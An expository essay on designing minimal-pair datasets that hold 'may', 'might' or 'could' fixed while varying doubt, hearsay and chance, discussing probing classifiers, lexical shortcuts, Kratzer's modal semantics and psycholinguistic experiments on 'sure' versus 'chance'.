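# Minimal pairs that keep the modal verb fixed and vary the kind of uncertainty

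## What the design holds fixed, and why

A minimal pair is a pair of sentences that differ in one respect and agree in every other, so that any difference in how people or machines respond to them must come from that one respect. Linguists have long used such pairs to study speakers, and researchers now use them to study language models. One design of this sort concerns uncertainty: it keeps the verb "may", "might" or "could" the same and varies the reason why something is uncertain. Take "The red team may start on Monday" at the end of three short passages:

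- Doubt: The organisers fixed the schedule last week, but I have not seen it. The red team may start on Monday.
- Hearsay: The organisers fixed the schedule last week, and a colleague told me that the red team has Monday. The red team may start on Monday.
- Chance: The organisers will draw lots tomorrow for the Monday start. The red team may start on Monday.

All three passages end with the same seven words, the target sentence, and together they form a matched set. In the doubt passage, an answer exists that the speaker doesn't know but could find by checking the schedule. In the hearsay passage, an answer also exists, but the speaker's only ground for the claim is someone else's report. In the chance passage, there is no answer yet, so even a speaker who knew every fact available today would have to say "may". The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same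 point by noting that no further context or training data would let a model predict heads on a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy.

The passages therefore vary the kind of uncertainty, which is separate from its degree. If only two teams compete, a listener could reasonably give the red team a probability of one half in both the doubt and the chance passage. The hearsay passage probably raises that probability, since the colleague named the red team, but it needn't, because a speaker can pass on a report and believe it completely or hardly at all. Turkish past-tense endings bear on where the speaker got the information, and *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) likewise keeps the source of a claim separate from the speaker's commitment to it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) varies the source in English by introducing the same news with either "Here is something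 else you learned" or "Someone said that".

"May" is a modal verb, like "might", "could" and "must", which present a situation as possible or necessary. Linguists usually sort the meanings of modals into two groups, root and epistemic. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with "Alex must be at school". If Alex's parents won't let him skip school, the sentence expresses an obligation, which is a root sense, as are permission and ability. If a parent finds his room empty in the morning, it expresses a conclusion about where he is, which is the epistemic sense, concerned with knowledge and belief. "The red team may start on Monday" also has a root reading, that somebody has given the team permission, and the passages have to rule it out. Linguists dispute whether doubt, hearsay and chance are separate meanings of the modal.

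One of the datasets that Başar and colleagues use is similar in form to this design. In each of its 160 items, a context sentence favours either the root or the epistemic sense of an identical target. No known dataset does this for doubt, hearsay and chance together.

### Activations and probes

A language model turns each piece of a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations at the word "may" depend on everything before it, so they can differ between the three passages even though the word is the same.

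A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical example from Bürger and colleagues (2024), who ran true and false statements through a model, recorded the activations at intermediate layers and trained a linear classifier to tell true from false. Using preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, the classifier labelled 94% of the test statements correctly. Such probes became popular in the second half of the 2010s, when researchers asked whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers must still be careful about what they conclude from the presence of information in a network.

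Minimal pairs limit what a probe could be responding to. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs "The Sun is a star" with "The Sun is a planet" and subtracts one set of activations from the other. The shared topic and sentence frame cancel, and what remains should reflect truth. The two sentences still differ by one word, however. In pairs that vary the kind of uncertainty, the modal is the obvious word to worry about, so the design holds it fixed.

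In *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025) illustrate how easily the choice of modal can be confounded with the certainty label. They built 3,114 pairs that contrast a certain with an uncertain wording, such as "must" with "might", and measured how far apart the activations at the last position lie in each layer. In the example they print, the prompt offers both verbs as options, and the two versions differ only in a final letter, A for "Must" and B for "Might". The distances grew with depth in all three models they tested, but a model could produce that pattern by tracking only the chosen word, or even the letter. Changing the word is a natural way to test how sensitive a model is to hedged wording, which was their question, but it can't show whether a model separates two uses of the same hedge.

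### The text's uncertainty and the model's own

The matched design concerns the uncertainty that a text describes, which can differ from a model's uncertainty about its own output. A model that is given the chance passage and asked why the speaker says "may" could answer "because nobody has drawn the lots yet" with almost no uncertainty about that answer. Conversely, "The capital of Burkina Faso is" contains no hedge, but a small model may spread its predictions for the next word over several cities.

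Models themselves sometimes confuse the two. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two passages with the same structure. Scientists believe it "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change in one passage, and that early vaccination raises the chance of autism in the other. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" the climate claim, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccination and autism. The scientists in the two passages were equally unsure, so the difference must come from what the model had already learned about the claims. For their baseline experiment, the researchers therefore chose statements that an outsider cannot check, such as that a named woman's boss has two pets. Statements about an unnamed red team's Monday have the same advantage,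 since models have no prior beliefs about them.

Much of the research on "uncertainty" in language models is about the model's own uncertainty. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled numerical values for 115 hedging expressions from studies of human readers. They then scored a model's answer by the average uncertainty its hedges, such as "might", convey, and checked whether the score predicts mistakes. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025), despite its title, is also about the model's own uncertainty. Its "types" are different directions in a model's activations, each of which predicts whether the model's output is correct on some kind of data or task.

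The distinction between chance and doubt resembles machine learning's distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which adds to the confusion. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as variability that no amount of further training could remove, and epistemic uncertainty as reflecting how far the training data inform the model about a particular prediction. The two distinctions are in a sense the same, but here the one in doubt is the speaker in the passage rather than the model. Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, adds a footnote to the linguists' use of "epistemic" to warn readers not to confuse it with the statistical use.

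A model's own uncertainty is distinct from the uncertainty a passage describes, but the two can still vary together in an experiment. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) sorts the sources of a model's own uncertainty into gaps in its knowledge, variability of acceptable outputs and ambiguity in the input. Ambiguity matters for a matched set because, if the chance passages make the target sentence's meaning clear and the doubt passages leave it vague, the model's uncertainty about that meaning will vary with the label, and a probe could score well by detecting vagueness.

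### How much the modal gives away

Suppose that someone collects 300 sentences, 100 of each kind, from writers who may use whichever modal they like. The counts below are invented.

| | might | may | could | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 70 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Hearsay | 20 | 70 | 10 | 100 |
| Chance | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

Now take a classifier whose only input is the modal. The best it can do is to answer, for each modal, with the label that most often accompanies it. To get its accuracy, count the commonest label for each modal, add these counts and divide by the total:

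$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\max_{k}\,n(m,k)$$

where $n(m,k)$ is the number of sentences with modal $m$ and kind of uncertainty $k$, and $N$ is the number of sentences. "Might" goes to doubt (70 correct), "may" to hearsay (70) and "could" to chance (80). That makes 220 out of 300, or 73%, where a constant guess would get 33%. A probe that reaches 73% on this set may have learned three word associations and nothing about uncertainty.

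The remedy is to make each modal equally common in every kind of uncertainty, though some modals can be more common than others. If each of the three kinds has 50 sentences with "might", 40 with "may" and 10 with "could", a classifier that predicts the kind from the modal alone gets 50 + 40 + 10 = 100 of the 300 sentences right, or one third. It can't do better, because each kind accounts for exactly a third of the uses of each modal. Matched sets always have this balance, because every target sentence occurs once under each kind.

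Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, generalise the requirement to every word: in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry information about the label. With three equally common labels, each should have probability one third given any word. They also supply a test for departures from this,

$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share of a label among the $n$ occurrences of a word and $p_0$ is the expected share. For "could" in the invented set, $\hat p$ is 0.8, $p_0$ is 1/3 and $n$ is 100, which gives a $z$ of about 9.9. "Might" and "may" come out at about 7.8. Anything above roughly 2.7 would count as a real association at the 1% level, with a correction for testing three words.

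Collecting more sentences doesn't remove such a skew. Gardner and colleagues model a biased writer as someone who discards a sentence with probability $r$ whenever the word and the label seem to clash. With two labels, the favoured label's share settles at $1/(2-r)$ as the dataset grows, which is two thirds when $r=0.5$.

Real modals are skewed as well, but how much the skew helps a modal-only classifier depends on the dataset. Başar and colleagues cite earlier counts from mostly written American English in which "may" is epistemic 83% of the time, and others in which "must" is root 84% of the time. In a set with equal numbers of the two verbs at those rates, the modal-only classifier would be right 83.5% of the time and a constant guess about half the time. In EPOS, the largest dataset they use, both verbs are mostly epistemic, with 875 epistemic and 134 root uses of "may", and 637 epistemic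 and 417 root uses of "must". The formula gives 1,512 out of 2,063, or 73% again, but always answering "epistemic" gets the same score, so knowing the modal adds nothing. A modal-only score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a constant guess for comparison.

Removing the association between modal and kind of uncertainty in advance is simpler than correcting for it afterwards. The standard correction comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They give every word in the vocabulary a random label, train a second probe on those labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference, called selectivity, is meant to show what the probe achieves beyond memorising words. This works for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where there are thousands of different words to memorise. With only three modals, almost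 any probe would learn the random labels perfectly, so selectivity would be negative for any real probe that made mistakes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, also notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as the kind of uncertainty.

### What matching the modal does not do

Balancing single words in a dataset can leave their combinations unbalanced. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a four-item toy training set for sentiment, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still memorise the two-word phrases, and it will then misclassify "not very good".

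An identical target sentence closes that gap within the sentence itself, because every phrase in it is equally common under all three kinds of uncertainty. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out a drawback: a dataset with every combination balanced has nothing left to learn. This is true of the target sentence alone, since without the context neither a person nor a model could identify the kind of uncertainty with better than one-third accuracy.

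With the modal fixed, the label has to be recoverable from the context, but words in the context can also provide shortcuts. The triplet at the top of this section has this flaw. "Told" occurs only in the hearsay passage and "lots" only in the chance passage, so a classifier that looks for those two words, and answers "doubt" when it finds neither, gets all three right without using the modal. If a whole dataset followed this pattern, fixing the modal would lower the accuracy of guessing from the modal alone from 73% to 33%, but searching for the two words would still be 100% accurate. Such lexical cues have to be removed when the dataset is built.

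Such cues can account for much of a probe's score. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports a probe that sorts prompts into six levels of difficulty with 90% accuracy (chance is 16.7%). A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 73%. The gap is some evidence that the activations hold more than vocabulary, though a better text classifier might have narrowed it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests this more directly, with probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On the ordinary test set, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94% and a word-count classifier scored 83%. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, the probe fell to 60% and the classifier to 39%. The probe clearly used information that word counts lack, but it still lost about a third of its score when the cues were misleading.

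## Whether one modal verb can express doubt, hearsay and chance

The three red-team passages use the same target sentence, but "may" could mean something different in each, or it could mean the same thing in all three while only the surrounding story changes. Which is right depends on what a modal contributes to a sentence, and most linguists start from the account that Angelika Kratzer began publishing in 1977.

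### A fixed force and a background from context

*Modality* (2011), a handbook article, sets out Kratzer's argument with the sentence "John may watch TV", which can mean that John has permission or that he is a TV watcher for all we know. Kratzer objected to explaining this with two verbs "may" that happen to sound alike, because two wouldn't be enough. John's permission could come from his father, his mother, a dormitory or a prison, and each would need its own "may". The same double meaning also occurs in unrelated languages, which would be a strange coincidence if it were an accident of English vocabulary.

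Speakers can also spell out which possibility they mean, as in "In view of his father's orders, John may watch TV." The added phrase doesn't sound redundant, so the "may" can't already include the father's orders. Kratzer proposed that this neutral "may" is the only one. When a speaker leaves the phrase out, the context supplies its content, which she called a conversational background.

On this account a modal has one fixed ingredient, its force: "may", "might" and "could" express possibility, and "must" and "should" express necessity. Everything else comes from the background. To state this exactly, linguists use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. A background supplies a set of propositions, for instance everything the speaker knows. Let $B$ be the set of worlds in which all those propositions are true, and let $p$ be the set of worlds in which the red team starts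 on Monday. Then

$$\text{"may } p\text{" is true} \iff B\cap p\neq\varnothing, \qquad \text{"must } p\text{" is true} \iff B\subseteq p.$$

"May" needs at least one world in $B$ where the red team starts, while "must" needs the team to start in all of them. (Kratzer's full account has a second background that ranks the worlds, but the three passages don't need it.)

To apply this to the passages, suppose that only a red and a blue team compete, that the organisers keep to any schedule they have fixed, and that the schedule names the blue team. The colleague in the hearsay passage has therefore misread it. The target sentence then comes out true or false as follows:

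| Background | Doubt passage | Hearsay passage | Chance passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker knows | true | true | true |
| Everything settled so far | false | false | true |
| What the colleague said | no report | true | no report |

In the doubt passage, the speaker hasn't seen the schedule, so as far as she knows, either team could start. If the background includes the schedule, no world remains in which the red team starts. In the chance passage, even the complete facts leave both outcomes open. The speaker's knowledge does too, because she knows only some of those facts, and they can't rule out an outcome that all the facts together allow.

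The row for what the speaker knows is awkward for the matched design, because a reader can take "may" to mean "for all I know" in all three passages, and the target sentence will be true every time. The passages suggest other backgrounds but don't require the reader to adopt any of them.

### Reports as facts and reports as content

Kratzer distinguishes two ways a report can enter a modal's background, which Kaufmann and Kaufmann (2019) explain in *Talking about Sources* with a newspaper article. In "Given the article in the Hampshire Gazette, Mary must have been re-elected", the speaker treats the article as a fact about the world and draws a conclusion from it. In the German counterpart, with "according to the article" and the modal "soll", the speaker passes on what the article claims. Kratzer's test is whether the speaker can go on with "But I wouldn't be surprised if she wasn't", on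 the grounds that the Gazette relies too much on exit polls. This continuation is fine after the German sentence but clashes with the "given" sentence.

Kaufmann and Kaufmann add that someone can reason from the fact that an article was published without believing anything it says. If the Gazette's editors oppose Mary and there was no fraud, an article alleging fraud is good evidence that she won. So is a front page about the American Hydrangea Society on the day after the election, since those editors would want to play down her victory.

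The speaker in the hearsay passage can also treat the colleague's claim as evidence, and "may" then expresses ordinary doubt based on a report. For a hearsay reading, "may" would have to take the content of the report as its background. English allows this, but the result isn't hearsay. "According to the forecast, it may rain" means that the forecast doesn't rule out rain. To pass on a firm prediction, a speaker has to say "According to the forecast, it will rain".

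"May" is hard to use for hearsay because its force is too weak. Kaufmann and Kaufmann define "according to $x$, $p$" as true when the content of $x$ is a subset of $p$, which is the condition for "must" above, whereas "may" requires only that the two overlap. German "soll" reports a claim outright. Maché (2021), in *Constraining the Identification of Epistemic Judges Across Different Syntactic Categories*, translates "Er soll sein Bruder sein" as "he is claimed to be his brother" and lists it separately from the epistemic "might". The colleague said flatly that the red team has Monday, so a "may" about the content of that report would be true but far too weak, just as it would be to say that some of the class passed when everyone did.

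English marks hearsay with separate words such as "reportedly", as Anand and Korotkova note in *Speech reports*, whereas 237 of the 414 languages in a survey they cite can mark a speaker's source grammatically. Georgian comes close to having a minimal pair. Speakers can use the same sentence, roughly "The dragon hid the treasure", after hearing a brother's report or after finding the dragon's cave empty. They can add "but that's not true" to a sentence of this form when it passes on a report, but not when it states their own inference.

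English "may" shows no such split. "The red team may start on Monday, but it won't" sounds contradictory after the hearsay passage, just as it does after the doubt passage. That alone doesn't rule out a hearsay meaning for "may", because Turkish speakers can't disown a report marked with the ending "-miş" either. But together with the mismatch in force, it makes such a meaning very unlikely. The reader learns from the passage, rather than from "may", that the speaker is relying on hearsay.

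The distinction between facts and content can group the three kinds of uncertainty in more than one way. Kaufmann and Kaufmann match epistemic modals with backgrounds of facts and reportative modals with backgrounds of content, which groups doubt with chance. Hacquard, in *The grammatical category of modality*, also builds on Kratzer but matches root modals with facts and epistemic modals with content, which groups doubt with hearsay. The difference is partly one of wording, since what a speaker knows is both a set of facts and the content of her mind. But because the groupings differ, neither safely predicts which kinds a language model will confuse.

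### "May", "might" and "could"

The handbook article lists only two readings for "may", doubt and permission, but several more for "have to". "The red team may start on Monday" sounds natural in the chance passage, but the doubt reading already explains this, so "may" probably has no separate chance reading.

The permission reading of "may" is hard to exclude. Maché notes that epistemic modals combine with descriptions of states that nobody can change, as in "He might be his brother", while circumstantial modals don't. "The red team may be the older of the two" therefore can't grant permission. It can't express chance either, because the teams' ages are already fixed. *Past possibility cross-linguistically* (Chen, Hohaus and colleagues, 2016) describes the general rule, which Cleo Condoravdi named the Diversity Condition: a claim about what circumstances leave open requires that the event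 happen in some background worlds and not in others. Past events fail this condition, so a chance reading needs an event that is still in the future at the time in question. But people also permit and forbid future events, so writers can avoid the permission reading by choosing events that nobody could permit, such as "The coin may land heads" or "The blue ticket may come out first".

Linguists disagree about "might" more than about any other modal. The handbook article gives it only epistemic readings, while Condoravdi found a chance reading when "have" follows it. Harr (2019), in *Epistemic "Might"*, a dissertation at the University of Maryland, argues that it is never epistemic. "Might" is useful for building a matched set because "The red team might start on Monday" isn't about permission or ability. Chen and colleagues note that "It might rain" goes with "tomorrow" but not with "right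 now", while "It might be raining" goes with both. A plain verb such as "start" therefore keeps the target sentence about the future, which leaves room for a chance reading.

"Could" has the widest range. It can express chance, as in the handbook article's example "The world as we know it could disappear", about what would happen if global warming continued, or "Dortmund could still win", about what was possible at an earlier moment in a match. It can also express doubt, as in "The keys could be in the drawer". But "The red team could start on Monday" can also mean that the team is fit enough to start, or can serve as a suggestion. Using coins or tickets as subjects helps here too, because it avoids the ability reading. The related verb "can" began as Old English "cunnan", "know how", and Hacquard traces it from there to ability, then to circumstantial possibility and, for some speakers,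 to epistemic possibility.

### What "might have" adds

Condoravdi pointed out in 2002 that "He might have won the game" has two readings. Someone who missed the game can say it to mean that, for all she knows, he won. Someone who watched him lose can say it to mean that he still had a chance at some point. Chen and colleagues separate the readings by adding "but he didn't", which is impossible if the speaker is expressing present ignorance and natural if she is describing a chance that was open in the past. Santorio's *Bounds for metaphysical modality* gives a similar contrast: "Al is tall and he might not be" is contradictory, but "Al is tall and he might not have been" is fine.

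Condoravdi derives the two readings from the order in which "might" and "have" apply. If "might" applies to "have won", the speaker says that a past win is possible now. If "have" applies to "might win", the speaker says that a win was possible in the past, when the result still lay ahead.

"Might have" is better for a matched set than a bare "may", because the context can force the target sentence to change meaning. For example, "The red team might have started on Monday" expresses doubt after "I was away on Monday and nobody has told me who started". It can't mean "for all I know" after "The organisers drew lots on Sunday and the blue team won", since the speaker knows that the red team didn't start. The reader has to take it as referring to a chance that existed before the draw.

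The drawback is that this speaker is no longer uncertain, so a probe could separate the two passages by detecting whether the outcome appears in the text. A third reading, whose existence many linguists have denied, offers a way to avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues repeat an example in which Sophie looks in the freezer, finds no ice cream and, when asked why she looked, answers, "There might have been ice cream in the freezer." She now knows there was none. Whether there was any was already settled when she opened the door, but she didn't yet know the answer.

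The freezer example shows that "but there wasn't" rules out present ignorance without establishing chance. It also suggests a better pair for the red team. In one passage, the speaker packed the red shirts on Sunday because she hadn't yet seen the schedule, which turned out to name the blue team. In the other, she packed them because the draw hadn't happened yet, and the blue team then won it. In both, she now knows the outcome and can explain her packing with "The red team might have started on Monday", so the passages differ only in the kind of past uncertainty. The pair's weakness is that readers may find it harder to interpret the sentence as describing past ignorance. Chen and colleagues report this difficulty with the Dutch and German equivalents, though a suitable context helps.

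"Could have" has the same readings and can also express an ability that someone didn't use, as in "She could have won, but she didn't try". "May have" is less useful because many speakers accept it only when they don't know whether something happened.

### Where the readings run together

Hearsay often comes with doubt. *How do rumours and reportative evidentiality match* describes rumours as second-hand information that is typically unconfirmed and often untrustworthy, so a speaker may want both to mark them as hearsay and to distance herself from them. The hearsay passage needs some doubt anyway, since a speaker who fully trusted her colleague would simply say that the red team starts on Monday.

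The overlap is harmless if doubt, hearsay and chance aren't treated as three values of one variable. They differ in two ways: whether the matter already has an answer, and whether the speaker is relying on a report. The three passages cover every combination except a report about a matter with no answer yet, as in "A colleague told me that the organisers will draw lots tomorrow". If a set lacks this combination, all its reports concern settled matters, and nobody can tell whether a probe responds to reports in general or only to reports about settled matters.

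"They say he may resign" raises a different problem, because the doubt may belong to the people who said it. Kratzer's account predicts this when "may" takes the content of a report as its background. According to Hacquard, an epistemic modal in a clause that reports speech or thought depends on the information of the person whose speech or thought it is, whereas in an independent sentence it depends on the speaker's. The remedy is to put the modal in its own sentence and have the source make an unhedged claim, as the colleague does in the hearsay passage. A reader could still take the target sentence as a continuation of the colleague's words, but that is unlikely when the colleague has expressed no doubt.

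The line between doubt and chance is harder to defend. Before someone tosses a coin, nobody can look up the result. Once the coin has landed under a hand, anyone who lifts the hand can see it, so by the definitions used here the uncertainty has changed from chance to doubt. Yet the probability is still one half, and people still talk about it the same way. Harr accepts "The reason the coin might be heads is that the toss was fair", said after the coin has landed.

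A determinist would say that the position of the hand and the force of the toss fix the result in advance, so that all chance is ignorance. Abusch's analysis of the past-chance reading of "might have" and "could have", in *Temporal and Circumstantial Dependence in Counterfactual Modals*, avoids this dispute. Her backgrounds contain circumstances rather than a tree of branching futures, and she points out that the analysis is compatible with determinism. The background can include the fairness of the coin and leave out the exact movement of the thumb.

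The drawback is that somebody has to choose the circumstances, and Kratzer herself, whom Harr quotes, called that choice "a rather slippery matter". For a dataset, it is enough to stipulate that a matter is open to chance if nobody could find out the result by ordinary means at the time of speaking. The draw for Monday meets this test. The schedule in the doubt passage is less clear-cut than it looks, because it settles the organisers' plan but not the event itself. The organisers could still change their minds, so doubt about a future start always involves a little chance. Targets with "might have" avoid this problem because they concern past events.

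### The case that "might" is never about knowledge

Harr argues from how people explain why a "might" claim is true. If someone says that John might be contagious, a listener can agree and add that the only reason he might be is that he still works in a hospital ward. But it sounds wrong to add that the only reason he might be is that we don't know his test results. Both explanations are fine with "it's plausible that he is" in place of "he might be". If "might" meant "for all we know", the missing test results should be an excellent reason why the claim is true.

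Harr anticipates several objections. "Possible" behaves like "might", so the contrast isn't between verbs and adjectives. Possibilities that depend on knowledge can also be explained, since "It's a live possibility for us that John is contagious, but only because we haven't asked him" is a normal thing to say. To test whether speakers avoid such explanations because they may soon learn more, Harr imagines two specialists who have just established that no test could ever tell whether John is contagious. Even for them, "He might be, but only because no test could tell" sounds wrong.

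On Harr's analysis, "John might be contagious" means that the relevant circumstances leave open the possibility that he is. Listeners infer that the speaker doesn't know whether he is, because someone who talks about what the circumstances leave open usually wants to know whether it is true and would say so if she knew. Similarly, they infer from "John is contagious" that the speaker believes it, although the sentence is about John and not her beliefs.

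The analysis also solves two old puzzles. Strangers can disagree about whether John might be contagious without knowing what information the others have, which would be odd if each were describing their own knowledge. And "Mary thinks that John might be contagious" attributes to Mary a belief about John, not a belief that she is uncertain.

The chance passage fits this view easily, but the doubt passage is harder to fit, because the schedule has settled who starts. Harr could reply that a conversation determines which circumstances count, and that not all of them have to. The speaker might be considering only that the red team has entered the competition. The explanation test seems to support this reply, since "The only reason it might start is that it entered" sounds better than "The only reason it might start is that I haven't seen the schedule".

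But nothing is more relevant to Monday's start than the schedule, and the obvious reason to leave out its content is that the speaker doesn't know it. Her knowledge would then still help determine which circumstances count. Harr maintains that relevance determines this, and that unknown facts can count too. For example, people may refuse to accept that John might be contagious until they find out whether he worked at the hospital this week or was away on a retreat. This reply answers the objection better in John's case than in the case of the schedule.

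The difference between "might" and "can" also needs explaining. "Hydrangeas aren't growing here, but they can grow here" is fine, whereas "but they might be growing here" contradicts the first half. If both verbs concern circumstances, ignorance can't explain the difference. Harr answers that "might" applies to whole propositions and "can" to things and places, and that chance uses of "might" produce similar contradictions. Santorio likewise argues that modals of past chance share much of this behaviour with epistemic ones. The explanation test is the strongest part of the case, but it consists of judgements about invented dialogues, which other speakers would have to confirm.

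### What a matched set would measure

If Harr is right, "might" means the same in the doubt and chance passages, and the passages differ in which circumstances count and in what a listener can infer about the speaker. Kratzer also gives the modal a single dictionary meaning, so her view is closer to Harr's than it sounds. Harr and Kratzer disagree about whether a speaker's ignorance can be part of what the sentence claims.

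A successful probe wouldn't settle that disagreement, because activations at "may" can carry information about schedules and lots from the earlier text, however the model handles the modal. The labels in a matched set should therefore name the kind of uncertainty the passage describes, not a sense of the verb. One check is to replace the target with a sentence that has no modal. If the probe does equally well there, its success doesn't depend on the modal. Claims about the sense of the verb need targets such as "might have started", where one reading can be false while the other is true.

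The table below gives the meanings each modal can have by itself. "Unavailable" under hearsay means the modal doesn't mark a report, though every form in the table can follow a report. The entries for doubt are based on the usual view, not Harr's.

| Modal | Doubt | Hearsay | Chance | Readings to keep out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| may | available | unavailable | doubtful | permission |
| might | available | unavailable | doubtful | none likely |
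| could | available | unavailable | available | ability, suggestion, past permission |
| might have | available | unavailable | available, for a past moment | past ignorance, unless intended |
| could have | available | unavailable | available, for a past moment | unused ability, past permission |

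## How readers and annotators interpret the same modal

Much of the evidence in the linguists' debate consists of judgements about single sentences, often made by the linguists themselves. Psychologists and corpus builders have consulted many more people. They have not, in any known study, asked readers to tell doubt, hearsay and chance apart in sentences with the same modal, but several studies cover part of the question. The most detailed experiments concern two phrases that contain no modal, "I am 90% sure" and "there is a 90% chance".

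### "Sure" and "chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, proposed that English speakers use "sure" for matters that somebody could know and "chance" for those they regard as random. It sounds natural to say you are "75% sure" that the Amazon is longer than the Nile, but odd to say there is "a 75% chance" that it is. The reverse is true of a coin toss. Most matters involve both knowability and randomness. A football result depends partly on the strength of the teams, which an expert can judge, and partly on luck. The researchers therefore treat the two as separate scales.

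They chose phrases that take a number so that they could compare wordings at the same degree of belief. This leaves out modals, since a word like "might" cannot be combined with a number such as 70%.

A search of the New York Times for 2008 and 2009 found 965 statements in which a person expresses uncertainty about an identifiable event. Of these, 361 used confidence words ("sure", "confident" or "certain") and 604 used likelihood words ("chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability"). Two coders who didn't know the hypothesis classified each statement. Likelihood words appeared in 71% of the statements about the future, but only 45% of those about the past and 46% of those about the present. The coders also judged whether the uncertainty came from the speaker's lack of knowledge or from randomness in the world. Confidence words appeared in 62% of the statements they attributed to lack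 of knowledge, and likelihood words in 73% of those they attributed to randomness.

These associations are moderate. A classifier using only the wording would be right about 62% of the time on equal numbers of future statements and past or present ones from this sample. The difference between past and future also disappeared in a regression that included the speaker's control over the event, the basis of the prediction and the coders' judgement of where the uncertainty came from. That judgement may have absorbed some of the effect, because the coders could see when the event took place. Still, the result suggests that the choice of words depends more on how speakers arrive at a prediction than on whether the matter is settled.

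In the next experiment, 154 students in Los Angeles each saw ten events, such as earning a certain grade average or a major earthquake hitting the city, and picked the more natural of "I am __% sure that" and "I think there is an __% chance that". They also rated how knowable and how random each event seemed, from 1 to 7. Each extra point of knowability raised the share of "sure" by about three percentage points, and each extra point of randomness lowered it by about two. Whether the event belonged to the participant's own life had a much larger effect, equal in the regression to moving an event from the bottom of the knowability scale to the top. Consistent with this, in a smaller study of 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives chose "sure" more often for events in their own future (a correlation of 0.34), but not reliably more often for events in the wider world.

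The students' wording also depended on how likely they thought the event was. They filled in 75% on average when they had chosen "sure" and 53% when they had chosen "chance". In natural wording, the kind of uncertainty therefore varies with its degree, and a probe trained on such wording could learn either.

Listeners notice the difference too. Another 128 students read pairs of speakers who gave the same number for the same event. Derek, for instance, is 90% sure that Chip wore a vest last week, while Lyle thinks there is a 90% chance that he did. Asked which speaker had seen Chip and which was thinking about how often Chip wears vests, 92% gave Derek the sighting and Lyle the habit. Over ten such items, the share of expected answers ranged from 61% to 92%. The average participant gave 7.8 expected answers where guessing would give 5, a difference of about one standard deviation. (These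 figures leave out 23 participants who sometimes matched both explanations to the same speaker, but including them doesn't change the pattern.)

Seeing both phrases side by side encourages people to look for a difference, so the effect may be smaller when they see only one. The last two experiments partly support this. In the first, 374 online participants completed openings such as "I am 60% sure that". The events they came up with were more knowable after "sure" or "confident" than after "chance" or "probability", and judges who saw the events without the openings agreed. But the wording, the percentage and the order of presentation together explained only 3% of the variation in the participants' ratings and 5% in the judges'.

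In the other experiment, each of 299 students saw a single phrase. They estimated whether a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before, given a vague or a clearer memory of seeing him and a statement of how often he wears one. The memory had more influence on students who had to say how sure they were, and the habit had more influence on those who had to state the chance. These two interactions with the phrase accounted for 3% and 4% of the variance, compared with 20% for the habit itself. The modal served as a mark of weak evidence, since students with the vague memory read that Tom "might have been wearing a cap" and those with the clearer one read that he "was wearing" one.

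People evidently distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, since they draw different conclusions from the same event and the same number when only the phrase changes. But the phrase also gives classifiers a lexical cue. If writers express doubt with "sure" and randomness with "chance", a classifier can often predict the label from those two words. "The red team may start on Monday" avoids this because it works both when the speaker hasn't seen the schedule and when the order hasn't been drawn yet.

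The term "random" in the experiments covers more than the chance reading. Chip's vest and Tom's cap are settled matters, but speakers can still talk about their "chance" if they reason from habits. The experiments therefore show two ways of thinking about an uncertain matter, and only indirectly a difference between settled and open matters. Ülkümen and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Robinson and colleagues that addresses this difference more directly. Children aged four to six chose differently depending on whether a chance event was still to come or had already happened out of sight. The difference is like that between a coin in the air and a coin under a hand, and the children responded to it without any help from the wording.

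### Items that readers have checked

The 160 items that Başar and colleagues use to test language models are much closer to a matched design. Each item has a context sentence and a target. Tulling and colleagues built them in 2021 for a neurolinguistic experiment, with 40 items for each combination of modal ("may" or "must") and context (root or epistemic). The target puts the modal in a clause after "that" and presents it from a third person's point of view. Twenty-five adults aged 19 to 52 confirmed that the items have the intended senses.

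Başar and colleagues call the target identical across each pair, but by their own description only the clause after "that" is identical. The verb that introduces the clause changes with the sense. In an invented example, "His mother insists that Tom must be at home" suggests an obligation, and "His mother concludes that Tom must be at home" suggests an inference, even without a context sentence. The changing verb helped to make the intended reading clear, which the original experiment needed. But the 25 readers approved the context and the verb together, so their answers don't show whether the context alone would have been enough. The same doubt applies to the larger language models, most of which separate the senses on these items more than 90% of the time.

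Reusing this form for doubt and hearsay would be worse, because a reporting verb such as "says" or "claims" is practically the hearsay label.

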